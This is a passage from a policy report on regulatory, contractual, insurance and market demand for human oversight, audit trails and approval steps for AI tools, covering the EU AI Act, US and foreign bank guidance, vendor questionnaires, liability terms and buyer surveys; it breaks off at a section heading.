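Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that such laws can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people often cannot provide the supervision the policies require. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to frontline staff, a legally backed form of what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

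Green proposes instead that an agency be required to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before it starts using the system. Such a rule would create more demand for tests of reviewers than for approval steps. Green's survey covered governments, but companies can shift blame in the same way.

A possible reply is that a well-written mandate can specify competence, time and authority. The newer laws go some way towards this:

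| Requirement | EU AI Act | Colorado | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Training | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence beyond the output | Not explicit | Primary evidence, if relevant and available | Any other relevant information |
| Minimum time | None | None | None |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, although the "necessary support" that the EU requires could include time. A fixed number of minutes would be crude, since some cases take seconds and others take days. But without some limit on workload, an employer could assign far more cases than anyone could read, even to a trained reviewer with full authority.

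Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers are supposed to remain aware of their tendency to trust AI too much. An inspector can confirm that they attended a course on automation bias, but attendance does not show whether they resist it. A high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer defers to the tool either, because the tool may usually be right. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, would help to distinguish deference from justified agreement. More detailed mandates can therefore address part of Green's objection, but they do not help where even a competent, unhurried person cannot tell that the output is wrong.

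### How postponed deadlines affect buying

The EU duties on design, logs and overseers do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. However, the Commission can limit the duties for some Annex I products where other safety laws give equivalent protection.

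The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had already paid for compliance gained little over those that had waited. Suppose a review feature costs $1,000 a month and its only value is legal compliance. A company that buys it at the start of December 2026 will spend $12,000 before the Annex III duties begin. It would do better to wait, or to have the vendor guarantee in the contract that the tool will comply by the deadline. Buying early makes sense only if the feature also prevents costly errors or takes a long time to install.

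The delay has a reasonable justification. Companies that follow official technical standards can presume they comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A company that buys a logging system before the relevant standard exists may have to replace the system. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time.

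The delay could become permanent for some systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model, and the exemption applies to buyers as well as vendors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. This is hard to do with AI products that change every few months, so the exemption may most benefit makers of older, more static software. It could also discourage vendors from improving oversight, since they might worry that adding an approval step would count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

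Similarly, anyone who bought features to comply with Colorado's 2024 law was preparing for duties that never took effect. The law replacing it is due to start within weeks, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups have complained about the tight timetable. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. If the state instead staggers the deadlines, the Chamber wants the highest-impact duties, such as meaningful human review, to come first.

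## Supervisory guidance for banks and insurers

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management that told banks how to check their models. The Fed numbered it SR 11-7. Guidance isn't law, but examiners read a bank's files and press the bank to fix weaknesses, and large banks set up specialist departments to follow SR 11-7. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a version that leaves out generative AI. If banks still ask vendors for the same evidence, the guidance is not their only reason.

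### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 dealt with models that turn data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will default. The regulators worried that a model might be wrong and that staff might use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

Supervisors expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models. People who had not built a model were to validate it by examining its design and comparing its results with what later happened. The bank was then to monitor the model and review it at least once a year. It also had to document the model well enough for a newcomer to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

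All this rested on a principle called "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term and says that the people doing this work need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in a profitable trading model may have the expertise but not the standing to get it changed.

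Effective challenge applies to the model as a whole. A loan officer who approves 40 AI-drafted documents has checked only those documents, and someone else must still ask whether the bank should use the tool at all, and for which loans.

### The demands on a vendor of credit memos

Bank staff set out the case for or against a loan in a credit memo. Suppose a vendor sells a generative AI tool that reads a company's accounts and drafts the memo. One draft lists $1.4 million a year to cover debt payments of $1 million, a ratio of 1.4, but omits a lease that costs $270,000 a year. Including the lease lowers the ratio to 1.1, and a bank that requires 1.2 would refuse the loan.

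It was never certain that SR 11-7 covered such a tool, because its definition of a model required quantitative output and a memo is mostly prose. A bank that chose to treat the tool as a model would have needed the vendor's help with each practice:

| Practice | What the bank needs to know | What it would ask the vendor for |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which version it is using, and for which loans | Version numbers and notice of changes |
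| Independent validation | How often the drafts are wrong | Access for testing and an account of the tool's design |
| Effective challenge | Whether its experts can restrict the tool | Controls that limit loan types or switch the tool off |
| Documentation | Where the tool is likely to fail | A written list of known limits |
| Monitoring | Whether the drafts are getting worse | A log of drafts, sources and staff corrections |

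A validator could find omissions like the missing lease, which source links would not reveal, by running the tool on 200 old loan files and comparing its drafts with memos that experienced staff wrote. If the log showed that staff corrected 3% of figures in March and 8% in June, after the vendor had changed the underlying model, the bank would know to investigate.

Frequent model changes are a problem in themselves. If a validation takes eight weeks and the vendor replaces the model every twelve, the bank spends two-thirds of its time using a version it has not finished validating, so it has good reason to pay for the right to stay on an older version.

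None of these practices requires the tool to pause before each memo goes out, and a credit officer or committee already has to approve the loan. Model risk management therefore creates demand mainly for audit trails, access for testing and control over versions, and much less for approval steps.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13), which describes much the same practices in looser terms. It calls an inventory "common industry practice" and replaces the annual review with reviews at a frequency that suits the model. Banks should generally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use it sooner if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

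The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance.

That promise changes less than it appears to. Rules from 2021, which SR 26-2 cites, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that examiners can still act if weak management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But that power may be weaker than it was. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices by which examiners tell a bank to fix something. In October the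 senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder to issue, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores a borrower, but not a generative tool that writes the memo about the score.

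Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything left out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean generative AI is still subject to the general expectations for banks. The bank with the faulty memo must still lend prudently and obey fair-lending law, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the draft. It must also check its suppliers. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on that subject, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November the OCC extended the comment period.

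Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

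### Examiners' questions about generative AI

In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request as of 13 November, so banks have not yet seen its questions.

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on 4 November. The title comes from a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. Its sixteen components include human approval, testing, vendor risk and "documentation and auditability".

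Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene in practice. The choice between them can depend on how serious an error would be, whether the bank could reverse it, how independently the system acts and how much work it handles. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. On that reasoning, a bank would want an approval step for the transaction agent before the drafting model.

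Banks do not have to follow the framework, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Still, a bank that knows what its examiner may ask about has reason to prepare answers, and a tool that keeps good records makes that easier.

By June, regulators were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reported that the regulators' questions extended to lending and underwriting. By October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny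 as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

Smaller banks face questions about AI too. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Supervision continues, although the formal guidance on generative AI may have disappeared.

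### Britain, Singapore and US insurers

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024. The principles, set out in SS1/23, apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They are similar to SR 11-7, including an inventory and independent validation, and a named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole process. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative output and has no exception for generative AI, so a British bank would find it harder to argue that a credit memo tool is not a model.

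Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person approve every output. A bank that took this view would spend more on records for the accountable manager and less on approval steps.

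Singapore has moved furthest in the opposite direction from the United States. Its central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

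Financial firms in Singapore will also be accountable for AI supplied by third parties (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). This gives them a reason to pass demands on to vendors. Under the 2025 draft, firms were expected to detect changes in a system's behaviour, be able to deactivate it, and revalidate it after a significant update (Fintech News Singapore, *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*). The central bank plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

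US states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which applies only in states that issue it. About half had done so by 2025. Insurers in those states should have a written programme for governing AI, and should seek contract terms that let them audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin also lets an insurer consider how far people are involved in final decisions when it decides how strict its other controls should be. An approval step could therefore let an insurer use lighter controls elsewhere, much as it can take a lender's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

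The NAIC has since drafted an evaluation tool with standard questions about how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they rely on. A dozen states signed up to pilot it in 2026. Standard questions should help vendors because one set of records could satisfy many insurers.

| Guidance | Applies mainly to | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
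| US, SR 26-2 | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Issued April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | No exclusion | In effect since May 2024 |
| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions | Included | Phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 |
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers in states that have issued it | Included | Adopted December 2023 |
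| NAIC evaluation tool | Insurers in pilot states | Included | State pilot in 2026 |

### Whether banks' demand outlasted the guidance

Little direct evidence shows how US banks treated generative AI vendors after April. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described banks as "revisiting" model risk management, which could mean stricter checks for some tools and fewer for others. CRA advises banks on the subject, so it has an interest in their revisiting it.

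Even clear proof that banks had kept every requirement would not necessarily show that they thought the checks were worth the cost. Banks might have kept them because examiners were still asking questions, because the promised request for information suggested that new guidance might follow, or because they already had validation departments. Those with branches in London or Singapore also had other supervisors to satisfy.

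Singapore's banking association published a handbook on generative AI guardrails in March 2026, more than six months before the final guidelines, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) reports that the central bank released a risk management toolkit in the same month, which it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The firms did this work before they had to, but they had already seen the draft guidelines, so it looks more like preparation for a rule than demand that arose without one.

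The best reason to expect demand to last is that a bank bears most of the loss on a bad loan. Suppose a bank produces 1,000 AI-drafted memos a year, and 1% contain an error that leads to a loan it should have refused, at an average loss of $200,000. If validation costs $150,000 a year and prevents 30% of these errors, it saves $600,000, so the bank should pay for it whatever regulators require. A bank with 100 memos a year would save only $60,000, so it would do better without validation unless the vendor arranged one independent validation and split the cost among many small banks.

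The case is weaker for a tool that answers customers' letters, because customers bear more of the harm. If the guidance was the main source of demand, banks will probably have relaxed their requirements for both tools since April. If the banks' own losses matter more, they will probably have kept the requirements for the lending tool and relaxed them for the letters tool.

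## Contracts, vendor questionnaires and insurance terms

Few companies have a validation department like a bank's, so most rely on what the vendor discloses and promises when they buy an AI tool. Their contracts, vendor questionnaires and insurance terms show which review features they ask for.

### Steps in a typical purchase

Suppose a company wants an AI tool that drafts replies to customers. Its security team first sends the vendor a questionnaire, which can be long. US universities share one called HECVAT, which covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. The current version has 321 questions, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*

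The vendor answers the questionnaire and attaches evidence. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's assessment of the vendor's security controls, and may also cover confidentiality or privacy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor has checked the vendor's procedures for managing AI risks against a 2023 international standard. The buyer can't learn from either document how often the tool makes mistakes or whether it waits for approval before sending a reply.

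The data-processing terms come next. They limit what the vendor may do with personal data and specify when the vendor must delete it. The main contract then covers price, warranties and liability.

Buyers often rely on certificates instead of asking harder questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that US state and local governments use to question AI vendors, and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Agencies often used SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide because nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour or its suitability for a particular job. The Australian government's standard terms offer a similar shortcut. A buyer can spell out what the vendor's risk management must cover, or use a short clause requiring compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update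 no. 327* (2025).

### How often buyers ask for each feature

Private companies rarely publish their vendor questionnaires, but public bodies do. Two examples are Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) and the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which Kuehnert and colleagues studied. Three sets of contract terms can be compared with them: the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, and *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft from GSA, the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing.

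| Document | Logs | Controls for the buyer's administrators | Human oversight | Approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue questionnaire | Asks what the vendor logs | Access controls, emergency stop | Asks who reviews outputs and how staff override them | Not required |
| GovAI FactSheet | No direct question | Configuration options, choice over model updates | Asks whether a person can overwrite outputs | Not required |
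| EU model clauses | Required | Stop button | Required | Not required |
| Australian template | Clause on logging capability | Stop control, veto over some model changes | Required | Not required |
| US draft of March 2026 | Audit trail required | Controls on personal data | Required | Not required |

All five cover human oversight and controls for the buyer, and the three sets of contract terms also cover logs. None requires a person to approve every action, as economic theory predicted. The theory also predicted a short list of costly actions that would need approval, but the standard terms leave each buyer to write that list. The EU clauses have an annex for specific oversight measures, but the clause that makes the annex binding is optional. Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that such clauses will disappoint buyers until someone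 develops a library of usable options for the annexes.

Purdue comes closest to asking for an approval step. It tells vendors to avoid phrases like "human in the loop" unless they are backed by a specific role, control or piece of evidence. In its example of a strong answer, the Send button stays disabled until a staff member edits the draft and ticks a "Reviewed" box, and supervisors audit 10% of sent emails each month. The monthly audit matters because a hurried employee could make a trivial edit and tick the box. Still, only two of Purdue's 18 questions are mainly about human involvement or overrides, and Purdue asks about logs only once, as a privacy risk.

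The security industry's standard questions seem to lean further towards records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) accompanies a list of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists a domain for logging and monitoring but none specifically for human oversight. Black Kite's commercial *BK-GA³™ AI Assessment Framework* has a category for each. Headings are only a rough guide to content, because a question about approval could appear under governance.

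Signed contracts may contain few terms specific to AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) reports that such terms rarely appeared in the more than 670 technology service and development agreements it searched, all signed since the start of 2023. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, many of which may have had little to do with AI. *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* (2026), from TermScout, which sells contract analysis, reports that AI terms moved in 2025 from separate addenda into core sections such as indemnities and audit rights. Both could be true if buyers negotiate AI terms when they buy AI but leave them out of other contracts.

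### Whether a missing feature loses the sale

A buyer may ask for a feature and then buy the tool without it. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 22 gave little or no relevant information on training data, and 21 reported no performance results. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", which does not specify who reviews what.

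Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies, but the coalition mainly checks that they have answered every question. A vendor can therefore pass this first check with a vague answer about human review. Kuehnert and colleagues did not track who won contracts, so some vendors may have lost sales later because of weak answers. Several vendors thought openness helped them, and some officials followed up on vague answers with further questions.

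Other evidence points to delays in contracting. The University of Massachusetts tells vendors that having a completed HECVAT ready speeds up the whole contract process. TermScout's *5 Reasons AI Terms Are Becoming the New Deal Breaker* describes deals stalling over training data, transparency and accountability, though TermScout has an interest in the problem. Delay gives vendors a reason to act. If a contract is worth $10,000 a month and questions about logs delay it by two months, the vendor loses $20,000, and it may face the same questions from the next customer.

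A public tender can provide better evidence, because a bid that lacks a mandatory feature fails. But even the US government has limited leverage. After contractors objected to GSA's March draft of an AI contract clause, the agency issued a narrower version in June. The new version covers only large language models that process government data, exempts those built into common commercial products and protects trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Another law firm, PilieroMazza, considers the duties on contractors it still covers "far more detailed and enforceable". The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

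### What an audit trail must contain

An audit trail is useful only if someone who was not there can follow it. Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to issue credits to customers. One invented record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | CR-20718-01 |
| User | J. Ortiz, accounts |
| Instruction | "Credit Halden Foods for the spoiled delivery on invoice 20718" |
| Model version | Vendor model 4.1.3, company instructions version 12 |
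| Data read | Invoice 20718; delivery report 553; credit policy, section 4 |
| Action | Issued a credit note for $4,200 |
| Approver | M. Chen, credit manager; opened the invoice but not the delivery report |
| Time | 3 November 2026: request 14:02:11, approval 14:02:49, action 14:02:51 |

The invoice was for 40 crates, but the delivery report lists only ten as spoiled, so the credit should have been $1,050. The record shows that the agent had the right report and misread it, and that Chen approved the credit within 38 seconds without opening the report. Without the "data read" field, the wholesaler could not tell a misreading from a missing document. The wholesaler can use the model version to find other credits issued by the same version. The approver's name is useful only if Chen has a separate login. If an automated reviewer approved the credit, the record should identify that system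 instead.

GSA's March draft is unusually specific about some of these fields. At a minimum, it would require a summary of the steps between input and output, the reason for sending a request to a particular model, and the sources the model used, with links and relevant excerpts. That minimum list does not include the approver's name, and the EU AI Act's logging rules for most high-risk systems don't require it either.

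Keeping an audit trail is harder when AI agents hand work to other agents. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a marketing article from a technology research firm, points out that agents can act and delegate without any person creating the paper trail that compliance staff expect. If the wholesaler's agent delegates a stock check to a second agent, both records need the same reference number, or nobody will be able to connect them later.

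### Keeping records and deleting them

The wholesaler's record contains a customer's name and details of a dispute. A law firm's or hospital's log would contain far more sensitive material, and a hacker could steal any stored copy or an opponent could demand it in court. Buyers therefore ask vendors to delete records as well as keep them.

Purdue's example of a strong answer about logging describes a vendor that stores prompts and outputs for 30 days, then permanently deletes them. If a student complained six weeks after receiving a wrong email, the university might still have the email but would have lost the prompt that produced it. The vendor could not follow that policy for a high-risk system in Europe once the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies.

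The European Commission's model clauses create a similar difficulty. The vendor must keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hand them over, but it must also destroy the buyer's data sets on request. A log that quotes a citizen's benefit application may contain some of the data the buyer wants destroyed. GSA's March draft would require vendors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but also to delete government data, which it defines to include logs, when the contract ends. If an incident happened 30 days before the end of a contract, the vendor would need a written instruction to keep the logs for the other 60 days.

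Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither the prompt nor the output after answering the request. This protects confidentiality, but the vendor has nothing to show an investigator, so a buyer that wants an audit trail must record the exchange in its own systems.

With customer-held encryption keys, the vendor stores the data but the buyer controls the key that makes it readable. LexisNexis added this option to its legal AI platform in May 2026 and reports that some of the 100 largest US law firms already use it, according to LawSites. A firm can lock the vendor out at once by withdrawing its key. If the same key encrypts the audit trail, withdrawing it also locks the trail, and destroying it makes the trail permanently unreadable. LexisNexis also offers audit trails and dual approvals in workspaces that law firms share with clients, but the approvals help control who sees a document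 and do not check the AI's work.

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must place a litigation hold on relevant records, which means preserving them even if its contract or policy says to delete them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers who used its API with zero data retention.

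One compromise is to split the record. The wholesaler could keep the user, model version, document numbers, approver and times for seven years, and delete the text of the instruction and the draft after 90 days unless a hold applies. It could later prove that Chen approved the credit, but it might no longer be able to show what Chen saw.

### Who pays when the tool is wrong

AI vendors' standard terms commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and make the customer responsible for checking output, with human review where appropriate. These terms cost the vendor nothing and do not require it to provide features that make checking easier. If an error causes a loss, the vendor can argue that the customer should have caught it. Buyers sometimes accept this responsibility. When Purdue asks who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, its example of a strong answer names the university's own director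 of admissions.

A vendor's warranty that the product matches its documentation could give buyers more protection. If the documentation describes an audit trail and the logs turn out to be empty, the buyer has a claim. But Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that only 17% of the AI contracts in one study contained such a warranty, compared with 42% of contracts for cloud software in general.

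Liability caps limit what the buyer can recover. In 2026 figures from Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, 99% of cloud software contracts on its platform set the general cap as a multiple of the fees, and 96% set it at one times the fees. If a company pays $120,000 a year for an AI tool and an error costs it $900,000, a cap of one year's fees leaves the company with $780,000 of the loss, even if the vendor is at fault. The figures cover all kinds of cloud software, so caps in AI contracts may differ.

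An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, for example that the tool's output infringes a copyright. Common Paper found indemnities in more than four in five contracts. They usually don't cover a loss the buyer suffers directly, such as an overpaid credit, and some are subject to the liability cap.

An indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay. The law firm Honigman considers AI vendor contracts heavily weighted towards vendors and questions the value of an indemnity without insurance behind it. Suppose an uninsured start-up has $2 million and 50 customers, each of which could claim up to $120,000. A single faulty model update could harm all of them at once. If each claimed the full amount, the claims would total $6 million, and each customer would receive at most $40,000.

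When the customer buys a service from a firm that uses AI, that firm has the duty to check the output instead. Australia's clauses for consultants and similar suppliers require them to get the buyer's approval before using AI, check the accuracy of its output and keep detailed records, according to AGS. The law firm Mallesons doubts that suppliers can guarantee accurate output, but thinks they can make sure someone oversees and checks it. A consultancy that signs these terms has a reason to buy verification features and audit trails.

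### Insurance after the 2026 exclusions

Insurance could weaken demand for human review by paying for mistakes, or strengthen it if insurers required careful checking. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to limit their risk by adding standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The three optional exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which writes policy wording that much of the industry uses.

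Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code.

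Verisk's descriptions of the forms contain no exception for output that a person has checked. If a cleaning company's chatbot told a customer to mix bleach with ammonia, the broadest exclusion could apply even if an employee had approved the answer. The company would then bear more of the loss and have more reason to prevent it, but an approval step would not restore its insurance cover.

General liability insurance doesn't cover many office errors. A badly drafted contract, for example, causes financial loss without injuring anyone, so the drafter would usually claim on professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for that insurance and for policies that protect directors. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to spot someone else's AI content and to the policyholder's own AI policies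 and procedures. A firm with this exclusion could therefore be uninsured both for the AI's error and for a claim that its review process was inadequate.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. McMullin expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. The law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common than explicit cover. Other policies may still pay for some losses. For example, if a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, cyber or property insurance might cover the loss (Jones Day, 2026).

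Specialist AI cover also exists. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) notes that policies with total limits in the eight figures, meaning at least $10 million, appeared during 2025 and 2026. Bauer then asks how such cover affects the penalty promises that providers can use to prove real oversight. In the model, the range of jobs for which one promise can serve as proof is at its widest proportional to

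W + (1 + λ) × q × K

where W is the provider's own capital, K is the most the insurer will pay, λ is the insurer's mark-up and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals whether the provider has kept its reviewers' skills. With $1 million of its own capital, $10 million of cover and a 20% mark-up, a provider gets a value of $1 million if the insurer never looks, and $7 million if the audit works half the time. Insurance without inspection adds nothing to the range. An insurer that did inspect would want training records, staffing rosters and logs of how reviewers handled the AI's failures, so its customers would have reason to buy audit trails.

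This is theory, with little public evidence that insurers behave this way. An insurer might ask about human review on an application form, refuse cover without it or reduce the premium for it. Only a refusal or a discount would give the buyer a direct financial reason to pay for the feature. As described, neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's exclusion makes cover or price depend on human review.

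## Surveys of business buyers

In the main surveys of 2026, most managers wanted people to oversee AI, but few wanted a person to approve everything it does. That suggests a market for approval steps on risky work, but its size is unclear because hardly any of the surveys covered what buyers would pay.

### The main results

Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, sponsored two of the surveys. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports on a July survey of 518 US executives. Zapier's *The future of AI transformation in 2026*, published in October 2025, covers 200 senior technical leaders in North America and Europe.

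Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, uses the group's survey of how organisations apply AI but does not give its sample size. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the software review site G2, draws on 303 interviews with business professionals. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, produced with the technology services firm Altimetrik, covers 505 senior executives at very large companies.

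| Survey | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roy | Does the organisation have an automated decision system with little or no routine human involvement? | 22% yes |
| Roy | Does it fully trust its own AI's predictions? | 17% yes |
| Gillespie | How much AI-powered work do people approve? | 30% only high-stakes actions, 29% most actions, 26% every action they feasibly can, 15% none |
| Zapier | Will every workflow always need human approval? | 4% yes |
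| G2 | What may AI do in sensitive work? | 77% assist, with human approval; 17% nothing on its own; 4% act within narrow limits |
| ISACA | How do people oversee AI decisions? | 36% approve most actions first, 26% review some afterwards, 11% step in after an alert, 20% don't know |
| HFS Research | Which three mechanisms does the organisation rely on most to build trust in AI? | 53% included human-in-the-loop processes |

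HFS Research prints its questions in full, while the published accounts of the other surveys mostly paraphrase theirs. The exact wording can change what a figure means. For example, HFS calls human involvement the "primary" mechanism, but it let executives choose three mechanisms, and 53% chose human involvement while 48% chose explainability tools.

"Fully trust" is also a demanding standard that excludes anyone who trusts the AI nearly all the time, so the trend is more informative than the share in any one year. Roy reports that the share with full trust in their own AI fell from 25% in 2023 to 17% in the 2026 survey. The models improved greatly over that period, so better models evidently don't make buyers more trusting straight away.

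### How the answers fit together

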